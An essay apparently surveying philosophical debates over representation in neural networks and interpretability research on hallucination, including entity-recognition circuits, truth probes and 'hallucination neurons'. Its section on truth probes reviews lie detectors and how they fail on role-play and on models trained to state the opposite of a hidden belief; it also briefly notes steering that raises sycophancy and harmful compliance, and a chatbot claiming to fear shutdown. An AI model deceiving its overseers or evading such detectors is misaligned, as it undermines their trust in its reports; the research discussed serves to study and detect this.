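Merleau-Ponty observed that a face seen upside down for some time becomes monstrous, with moving eyeballs where the mouth should be. A network trained only on upright faces also does badly on inverted ones. Beckmann and colleagues argue that if the network had translated the face into symbols, it could simply have undone the rotation. They also discuss an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer in which a person looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects, and especially faces, serve as anchors for this shift. RotNet, a network trained to tell how far a picture had been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), also relied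 on faces and objects.

The failure with inverted faces is weak evidence against representation, because a symbol system without a rule for rotation would also fail. RotNet's success arguably supports the idea of representation. A network that judges a picture's rotation from the way a face is turned must respond to the face's orientation, and many researchers would say that it represents that orientation.

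David Hume thought that mental images were faint copies of past perceptions. Jean-Paul Sartre replied that imagining is something we do, as seeing is, and that there is no picture in the mind. Beckmann and colleagues compare this with DeepDream, a technique that adjusts random noise until a trained image classifier responds strongly to it as, say, a banana. The classifier stores no picture of a banana, but its process for recognising bananas can be used to make a picture of one. The researchers suggest that people may similarly imagine red by reviving the process they use to recognise it.

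Sartre also noticed that someone can imagine the Pantheon and be unable to count its columns, or imagine a friend from the front and in profile at once. DeepDream's pictures have the same vagueness and mixture of viewpoints, whereas a stored photograph would show a definite number of columns. This is a good argument against stored photographs but not against representations in general, because many representations are indefinite. For example, the sentence "The Pantheon has columns" doesn't specify how many.

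Language is the hardest case, because words *are* symbols. Beckmann and colleagues accept that people use symbols but deny that hidden symbols make all our thinking possible. They treat a concept as a habit that lets us recognise things, as image classifiers do, and draw inferences, as language models do. Someone who has never seen a platypus can still know that it is a mammal. They concede that the comparison with networks has limits, because people acquire language within a community and share a world with others, and networks have no equivalent.

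They introduce the term "re-presentation", with a hyphen, for the revival of earlier experience. They say that if a region of a network plays a specific role in the network's task, we can regard that region's activation patterns as a re-presentation. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Someone who thinks a pattern represents the subject's number also thinks it plays a specific role, so the remaining question is whether that role includes standing for something.

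### Representations for whom?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann, the first author of the 2023 paper, and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz discuss several experiments in which changing a network's activations according to an engineer's reading of them changed the network's behaviour to match. This match would be a coincidence if the activations were representations only for the engineer.

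One of their examples is the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to images of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. Its activation was strongest only for that bridge, so it probably didn't stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers set its activation to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

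Othello-GPT is a better example because the edits had more precise effects. Beckmann and Queloz retell Kenneth Li's story about two friends who call out their moves as they play Othello beside a window. A crow that can hear them but can't see the board starts calling out legal moves. On its perch, the friends find seeds arranged like the pieces in their game. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new position. So the crow plainly uses the seeds, which the friends can also read.

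Beckmann and colleagues acknowledged that removing certain units can damage a particular ability, but said this shows only that some regions play a particular part in turning inputs into outputs. That is a fair reading of removal experiments, but it doesn't account for the Othello edits. After its activations were edited, the network proposed moves that suited a position nobody had given it. The simplest explanation is that the network uses those activations to keep track of the board.

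The claim that representations exist only for the engineer may still be right about other activations. For example, An and colleagues found that they could read information about position from a Llama model's activations, but that this information barely helped the model answer questions.

The other two points about embeddings are weaker. A street map represents Toronto's streets even though nobody could rebuild the city from it. An activation pattern belongs to one input, but a direction that many patterns share can correspond to a general property.

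### Taking a network apart

In 2023, Beckmann and colleagues wrote that breaking networks down into operations on symbols "seems nowhere near". The transformer that learned clock arithmetic is a useful test of this claim, because Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure it uses.

The network had to add numbers from 0 to 112 and start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It turned each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full circle. To add two angles α and β, it used the standard formulas

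cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Turning 55 steps and then 71 more makes 126 steps, which is once round the 113-step circle plus 13, so the network didn't need to subtract 113 separately.

It then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. One circle isn't precise enough, because 14 scores almost as well as 13. The network got the precision it needed by doing the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds. The table shows this with just two circles, where each step is 1/113 of a turn on one and 20/113 on the other.

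| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14 but places 13 and 30 close together. The slow circle separates 13 from 30, so only the right answer scores high on both.

To check this account, the researchers switched off the parts of the network they thought carried out the procedure, then switched off everything else instead. By repeating this at different points in training, they could follow the procedure as it formed and replaced memorised answers.

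A person can follow this network's computation step by step, and the values at each step have a clear interpretation. But the steps aren't operations on symbols in the Turing machine's sense, because the network works with continuous positions on circles. So the result refutes the idea that networks are opaque by nature, but not the narrower claim that they don't run on symbols. The work on pattern puzzles and family trees, which found reusable markers for roles, is better evidence against that claim.

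It is also a tiny network with one task. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel in larger models. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and another that it ends in 95, which together give 95. Elsewhere in the same model, memorised text and crude rules of thumb may compete with better procedures. Nobody has completely decomposed a language model, and there may not be one tidy procedure to find. Beckmann and colleagues were right to doubt the ideal of complete decomposition. But a system can contain representations even if we understand it only partly, as neuroscientists assume when they study the brain.

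### Meanings that nobody assigned

The step from "nobody assigned a meaning to this state" to "this state has no meaning" assumes that all representation works as it does in a Turing machine. If the step were valid, it would also apply to brains, because nobody assigned meanings to neurons. A phenomenologist may welcome that result, but then the argument isn't specific to neural networks, and anyone who thinks a frog's brain can represent a fly will already have rejected it.

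As with the frog, a history of selection can give a state a function without a designer, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that training is such a history. It can still be unclear exactly what the function is, but that leaves open which meaning the state has, not whether it has one.

The worry that nobody can step outside their own mind is also weaker for networks. A researcher studying Othello-GPT can compare its activations with the board, just as the person who sets up a Turing machine can compare its tape with the world.

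### Does the argument reach maps and distributed patterns?

Beckmann and colleagues argue against representations defined as symbols. In a footnote, they quote Francisco Varela, a biologist and critic of cognitivism. He considered representation in a broad sense relatively uncontroversial, but objected to the further claim that intelligence requires a symbolic code.

Their argument therefore does little to undermine distributed accounts. As a distributed account predicts, the four-unit patterns for the towns fail the test that every element must represent something, but they still encode the towns' positions.

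Dreyfus denied that people find their way with inner maps, and Beckmann and colleagues criticise the idea that networks learn world models. They associate it with the belief that an agent has no direct access to the world and can deal only with its own model. But someone can use a street map while looking at the street, and we can say that a network has a map of a grid without taking a position on whether perception is direct. The case against inner maps depends on evidence that a person or network manages without them, and for networks that evidence varies from model to model.

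### Is having an effect the same as being about something?

A phenomenologist can accept all these experiments and still object that nothing so far shows that a direction in Claude is about anything, in the way that my thought of the Golden Gate Bridge is about the bridge. Turning a screw in a clock also changes the clock's behaviour in predictable ways, but we wouldn't say that the screw is about the time.

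Beckmann and Queloz take a version of this objection seriously. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated source will form internal variables that correlate with variables in the source, simply because this compresses the data efficiently. They also consider a climate model with no variable for jet streams. Someone with the right knowledge could still find jet streams in its calculations, but wouldn't say that the model understands them.

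They answer with three observations about Othello-GPT. Simple linear probes can read the board from its activations. The directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so that together they form a rough copy of the board. Editing those activations changes the model's moves. The first observation shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that it is about anything. The second is less secure than it sounds. Beckmann and Queloz point out that they didn't test whether the model uses the arrangement, and that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it even with probes trained on random data derived from the moves. The argument therefore depends mostly on the edits.

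Together, the edits and the history of training show that the network has a state that tracks the board, guides the moves and can be wrong about a particular square. The screw in the clock is different because no position of the screw is a mistake about the time. Such a state seems to be enough for most scientific uses of the word "representation".

This won't satisfy someone who thinks that a state can be about an object only if the object *appears* to somebody. On that view, a paper map is about a city only because people read it, and the later layers of a network don't count as readers, however well they use what the earlier layers provide. This position is consistent, but it turns the dispute about representation into one about consciousness. Editing a network's activations couldn't settle that dispute, and researchers who say that a network represents the board aren't claiming that the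 board appears to the network.

### What has changed since 2023

Beckmann's 2023 paper treats terms such as "representation" and "world model" as signs that deep learning has adopted cognitivism's assumptions. But in a later paper, he and Queloz argue that language models form internal representations that work much like concepts, connect them into facts, and sometimes discover general principles, such as the procedure for clock arithmetic. They count these as three kinds of understanding. They don't cite the 2023 paper, so readers have to work out how the two fit together.

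Some of the change reflects new evidence. Researchers published their work on the millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the detailed studies of how Claude adds numbers, after the first paper appeared. The second paper also uses a broader notion of representation, which doesn't require symbols like those on a Turing machine's tape. Someone could accept this notion and still agree with most of the 2023 criticism of cognitivism.

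Beckmann and Queloz also say that a network learns to tell two things apart only if doing so improves its outputs, which is close to the earlier idea of a grip on the data. They think that language models lack the human drive to explain many things with a few principles. For example, a model may contain a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the argument sounds plausible may outweigh it. The "committee" they describe is very unlike a mind that runs on a single system of symbols.

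### Patterns without a speaker

Durt and colleagues also work in the phenomenological tradition, but they focus mainly on the text that models learn from. They asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic, and it replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts, though it had experienced neither. They argue that it could write this because human language is already full of patterns that people use to make sense of their lives. They compare language to a glove that many hands have shaped, and a language model to an empty glove that electronics move from inside.

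This helps explain how a model can learn so much from text alone. Written language preserves some of what people do with words, so a system that models its patterns also captures part of the meaning. Durt and colleagues therefore disagree with Bender and Koller's sharp separation between the form of language and its meaning, but still deny that language models understand anything.

This is an incomplete account of what happens inside a model. Finding patterns in vast amounts of text may require internal states that track grammar, places or people, and Durt and colleagues say that models represent texts as vectors. Their view conflicts with claims about understanding and consciousness much more than with claims about representation. It would be an alternative to representation only if they added that models do nothing more than associate words with one another. They say something like this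 about a chatbot that claimed to fear being switched off. It may be true of that reply, but it is hard to extend to a network that produces legal moves for Othello positions that no game can reach.

### Does it need a body?

Varela and others developed *enactivism*, which took many ideas from phenomenology. Enactivists describe an organism and its environment from the outside, as a biologist might, and argue that the organism brings about a meaningful world through what it senses and does. Phenomenology instead begins within experience, where a person finds self and environment already connected.

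The difference matters for language models. An enactivist will ask what a system's sensing and acting consist of, and Varela was naturally interested in Rodney Brooks's robots, which had to find their way around by themselves. A model trained only on text looks like a poor candidate by that standard. Beckmann and colleagues can't object in the same way, because they compare single habits with networks trained on single tasks. They treat the network's lack of a body as a limit on the analogy.

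Enactivism is easier to test than phenomenology because it makes claims about systems that an observer can study. If a system had to act in an environment to have internal states that track the world, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves shouldn't have any, but such a network has a state that tracks the board. Enactivists can answer that a board game isn't a world that matters to the network, because the network has nothing at stake in it. That may be a good reason to deny that the network has a mind, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the state.

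### One world or many?

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of technology, defends representation by drawing on Immanuel Kant, who thought that the mind has to organise what it receives before it can experience a world. Kant called the act of combining many representations into one *synthesis*. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that language models perform a kind of synthesis too, and that they produce real language rather than an imitation of it because they unify representations into a structure. But she holds that they have no access to things outside them, so they build "a representational world within". She leaves open whether they understand anything.

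Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that a model's language is real but rejects the idea that it is about a separate world. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can recognise something as language only if we can understand a good part of it. On this view, if we understand what a model writes about tables, it is writing about the same tables we sit at. Denson would also prefer to set the notion of representation aside for now. In an example from Husserl, someone walks around a tree, and the partial views come together before the person reflects on them. The early Sartre argued that no self is needed to unify these views, and Denson thinks that a language model might work similarly.

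Fazi replies that the unity she means belongs to a structure, not a self, and that representation is technically central to how the models work. She also thinks Davidson misread the philosophers he criticised. Thomas Kuhn, for example, came to believe that only some groups of terms resist translation between theories, which doesn't put their users in different worlds.

The experiments on geography support Denson's view of worlds and Fazi's view of representation. When Chen and colleagues disturbed a model's coordinates for cities, its answers about those cities got worse. The internal structure was useful because it matched the Earth, and we need to mention both to explain the result.

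Fazi's position also makes it hard to explain mistakes. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge. If its internal states are only about a world inside the model, the answer may conflict with other answers the model would give, but it can't be wrong about the bridge. If the model's other states fit the wrong year, the answer isn't a mistake on this view.

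## What happens inside a language model when it hallucinates?

Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game, although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they put the same question in a chat format, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced why the two responses differed.

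"Pickleball" is a reasonable continuation because sentences like this in the training data usually name a sport. The model learned to decline to answer only later, when its developers trained it as an assistant. The researchers therefore looked for a mechanism that prevents hallucination and for the ways it can fail.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

The researchers built a partial copy of Claude in which 30 million new units replace the ordinary ones in the layers that work on one token at a time. Few of the new units are active at once, and the researchers labelled them by the kinds of text that activate them. For any one prompt, they could then calculate which units strengthened or weakened which others. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

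When a user asks about Batkin, one group of units pushes the model towards naming a sport. A second group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushes more strongly towards an apology. Units active in nearly any chat activate this second group, so the model refuses by default. Units that respond to unfamiliar names activate it further. Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" units, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

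The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" activity during the Batkin question. Claude then named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they weakened the same activity during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

They also found a hallucination that occurred without any changes to Claude's internal activity. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. The "known answer" units were inactive for Batson but active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made Claude decline to answer the Karpathy question too.

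Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model refuses whenever the "can't answer" total is above 3, and any chat contributes 5. An unfamiliar name adds 2, so the total for Batkin is 7 and the model refuses. Jordan's name subtracts 5, leaving 0, so the model answers. Karpathy's name subtracts 3, leaving 2, so the model answers here too. His name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model can supply a particular fact about the person.

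The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The copy also reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why information moves from one token to another. Some tests went against the hypothesis. For example, strengthening the "unknown name" units wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. The edits generally had to be much larger than natural activations. The edits show that these units can produce or prevent a hallucination, but not how many ordinary hallucinations the units account for.

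### Recognising a name in other models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar signals in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the rest.

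The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that were active at the end of a known name but not an unknown one, or the reverse. The best directions worked for all four kinds of item. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As with Claude, the edits were very large, about twice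 the length of the vectors they changed, but the researchers also added random directions of the same size as a comparison.

The directions came from autoencoders trained only on the base model, before any chat training. So training a model to decline questions probably uses a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model has already learned.

The same directions affect how the model looks up facts. In later layers, some attention heads fetch information about a person from the vector at the end of the name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored.

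A model can also recognise something and still have the wrong fact stored about it. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Editing the recognition signals affected this answer too.

### Four points of failure

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may have failed at any of four points:

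- *Storage.* Its weights don't contain the fact.
- *Retrieval.* Its weights contain the fact, but the question doesn't bring it out.
- *Recognition of ignorance.* It has no good answer available, and nothing stops it from answering anyway.
- *Expression.* Its activations contain the right answer, or a sign that the answer is doubtful, but the output doesn't reflect this.

One hallucination can have several of these causes. In the Karpathy case, Claude failed to detect that it couldn't recall his papers, but the study doesn't show whether their titles were missing from its weights or just hard to retrieve.

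*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tried to distinguish whether 13 models had stored a fact from whether they could recall it. It found that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Letting the models write out their reasoning first cut this to 11–12%. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures of recall. These failures were most common for obscure facts and for questions that asked about a fact in the harder direction. Asking who wrote a book, for example, may be harder than asking what its author wrote.

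Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of these commercial models, so "encoded" here presumably means that some prompt could elicit the fact. Such a prompt would show that the information was in the weights, but not which step of retrieval failed. Ferrando and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Lei Yu and others that retrieval can fail at two steps. Early layers may not add enough information to the vector for a name, or later layers may not extract the right item from it.

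Ferrando and colleagues also found that the chat model Gemma 2B gave answers despite internal signs that they might be wrong, which appears to be a failure of expression. Just before the model answered, one direction tended to be more active if the answer was going to be wrong. In ordinary text, the same direction responded to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Its AUC was 0.73, meaning that if one wrong answer and one right answer were picked at random, the direction would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of error.

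### Better information than the answer shows

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answers were right. They tested four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families on ten sets of questions.

How well a probe could tell whether an answer was correct depended heavily on which token it read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions with the chat version of Mistral 7B, a probe on the last token of the output had an AUC of 0.71, while a probe on the answer itself reached 0.85. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.66.

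The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose one answer. For some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's usual method. The gains were large when the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, and when it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. The model's activations evidently differed between right and wrong answers, even though it didn't favor the right ones.

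A probe's success doesn't show that the model had the right answer and failed to express it, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Orgad and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether it does. They raise the possibility that mechanisms favouring likely text override those favouring truth.

The probes' performance also varied with the kind of error. They were good at identifying questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Guessing seems to leave clearer traces in the model than a consistent mistake does, which would make confident errors harder to catch.

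A probe trained on one task also tended to fail on others. Most scores on new tasks were above chance, but a method that ignored the activations and used only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer did about as well. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, and no universal one.

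### How truth probes have fared

In 2024 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that probes trained on sentences without "not" failed on the negated versions of the same sentences. The result was awkward for other researchers who had hoped to find a single direction that separates true statements from false ones.

A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might detect truth, or only that Paris and France belong together. Testing the probe on "Paris is not in France" can distinguish the two, because that sentence is false even though the names belong together.

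*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) ran this kind of test at every layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but on negated facts the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0. Chance is 0.5, and an AUC near 0 means that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones, as we would expect if they detected which names belong together. Probes from the middle layers also worked on negated facts. The model apparently takes several layers to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, so Levinstein and Herrmann's result may depend on which layer is probed.

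*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the choice of model matters more than the type of probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating statements did not affect the accuracy of its probes but made the models worse at judging the statements when asked directly. The paper still concludes, in the words of its title, that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

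Negation is one of several difficulties, and perhaps not the worst. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

Lie-detection probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers both came from the same character. A probe can seem to detect truth when it has only learned to tell a conspiracy theorist from an ordinary assistant, and that distinction doesn't help when both answers come from the conspiracy theorist.

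In the largest comparison, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. The detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 (averaged over lies and honest answers). That figure overstates its accuracy, because Cooney had already used written reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

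Lie detectors are designed to detect cases where a model has the right information but outputs something else. Even a perfect one might miss the pickleball answer, because the model had no better information about Michael Batkin.

### Why imitating text produces false facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that basic training on text would produce errors even if the text contained none. It begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. You can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

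Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday mentions from the same source will be of people whose birthdays aren't in the collection. A model that imitates the source will state dates for these people too, but it has no information about which date is right, so it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

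The researchers turn this into a theorem. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and *N* is the number of examples. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and *s* at 20%, the error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ.

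The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. For all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the source. If δ isn't zero, raising or lowering all those probabilities together would make the model fit the training text better. Ordinary training should therefore make δ small, which rules out the only easy way for a model to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

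Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result that covers other kinds of error. Any language model can be used to judge answers, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. The rate at which the model produces errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges answers, minus some correction terms. If its judgments are no better than a coin toss, nearly everything it produces will be wrong. A model can judge badly because the facts are arbitrary or because it is poorly suited to the task. As an example of the second case, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered 1.

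None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed database and a calculator could answer what it can and otherwise output "I don't know". It would avoid errors but imitate human text poorly. The theorem applies to models that imitate well, and developers can later train a model to do something other than imitate text.

The theory also barely deals with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that can occur in the source. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid answers from errors and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

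### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the errors that persist after developers train models further. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40 and can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones, while the other says "I don't know" to all 40.

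| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual rule, in the first row, the model that makes 30 false claims ranks above the one that makes none. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to gain

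*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means losing one point per error, and 75% means losing three. (The 2025 paper gives the second penalty as two, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Nine of the ten popular tests examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, presents a later version of the argument.

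The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists. How much hallucination it causes depends on how closely developers train their models to do well on such tests. Three of the four authors work for OpenAI, one of those developers. There are also incentives in the other direction. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions it couldn't answer, and the Karpathy error occurred because that training worked imperfectly.

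### Are there hallucination neurons?

If training encourages guessing, some part of the network might be responsible for the guesses. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual units that predict hallucination. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six models and measured how much each unit contributed at the answer tokens. They then trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. Fewer than one unit in a thousand kept a nonzero weight.

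For Gemma 3 27B, these "H-neurons" identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 65% for the same number of random units. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an imaginary medicine, their accuracy was 96%, compared with 58% for random units. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons' accuracy on the imaginary items was only 43%, worse than that of random units.

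The researchers then multiplied the activations of these units by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), follow misleading information, give up a right answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the units promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want, which would include inventing an answer about Batkin. The units also predicted errors in the base models, so they seem to originate in the initial training on text, as Kalai and colleagues' theory would suggest.

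Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of this work in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two models of 4 billion parameters and stricter labels. They trained their classifiers only on questions that a model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. The classifiers still detected hallucinations, with AUCs for Gemma 3 4B of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

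Intervention had much smaller effects. Switching off the nine units chosen for trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. In the other model, switching off seven units lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Both drops were statistically significant when compared with the unedited model, which Cavus and colleagues take as confirmation that the units affect behaviour. But in the trivia experiment, switching off random units from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the chosen units.

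It is also odd that switching off hallucination neurons should make a model less accurate. This may be because the marking scheme counted refusals as wrong, so a less compliant model would lose points by declining to answer. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many of the lost points were refusals and how many were new false answers, and without that breakdown we can't tell whether the neurons cause hallucination.

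The chosen units were also not special, since 19 of the 22 selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions were strongly correlated with units that the classifier had not selected. With a penalty that spreads weight across correlated units, at most a quarter of the original choices stayed near the top of the ranking. The lists for trivia and biomedical questions had four units in common, but no unit was on all three lists.

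## What does each account say a hallucination is?

A researcher can find where an answer went wrong and still not know what kind of mistake it was. Suppose a user asks a language model who Nora Pellwick is. She is a dentist in Leeds, and nothing in the training data is about her, but her name seems familiar enough to switch off the model's usual refusal. The model replies that she is a marine biologist, born in Plymouth in 1952, who taught at the University of Southampton and wrote a standard work on seagrass.

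The accounts of representation explain this biography differently. They also predict different findings inside the model and suggest different repairs.

### A wrong filler or an empty form

If the model works with symbols, it represents a biography as a structure of roles, such as profession and birthplace, with a filler for each. It may have bound the wrong filler to a role. Perhaps its training data included a marine biologist called Nora Penwick, and it attached her profession to Pellwick. A researcher should then find a reusable marker for Pellwick with "marine biologist" attached to it. Replacing that filler with "dentist" should change the answer to every question that depends on it, such as what Pellwick studied. Qin and colleagues deliberately produced errors of roughly this kind by implanting false memories about families. On this account, the remedy is to correct only the faulty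 binding.

However, those families appeared in the prompt. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that models express facts from training differently, by adding features for a person's attributes to the vectors at the person's name. So their own results don't show that a model recalls biographies by binding fillers to roles.

The model might also have a well-formed structure but no facts to fill it. It has learned that a biography needs a profession, a birthplace and an employer, and it fills each role with something likely. If a researcher asks the question many times, the roles should stay the same while the fillers change. Correcting a binding would not help, because the model doesn't contain the right filler. It needs a way to leave a role empty and output "I don't know", or a database from which to fill the role.

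### A position on the map

If the model has something like a map of people, it gives Pellwick a position in its activation space, perhaps near other British women with similar names. Later layers compute her profession from that position. If her region of the map is distorted, the model should make related mistakes about people near her on the map too. Correcting the distances should fix many answers at once, including answers about people the researcher didn't use to make the correction.

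Chen and colleagues' experiment on cities is some evidence against this as a general explanation. If distorted coordinates had caused most of the models' mistakes, correcting the coordinates should have fixed many of them, but it helped only a little.

The map may instead be blank where Pellwick is. A mapmaker can mark an area as unsurveyed, but activation space has no such marking, because every list of numbers of the right length is a point in it. An unfamiliar name therefore gets a position even if training put no information there, and later layers calculate a profession from that position as they would for Marie Curie. Gradually moving Pellwick's pattern towards those of painters should change her biography in an orderly way, with her employer and best-known work changing along with her profession. To prevent such errors, developers could measure how far a pattern lies from the regions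 that training covered well and have the model decline to answer beyond a certain distance.

### A blend of other people

In a 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested a different explanation, that hallucinations come from "blending things of the general kind that tend to go together". *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) takes this as a starting point. Pinker's explanation fits the distributed view, in which Pellwick's pattern overlaps with the patterns for many other people and each overlap may contribute a detail. The pentagon of five features showed how this can happen, since two features that were on together produced a reading for a third that was off.

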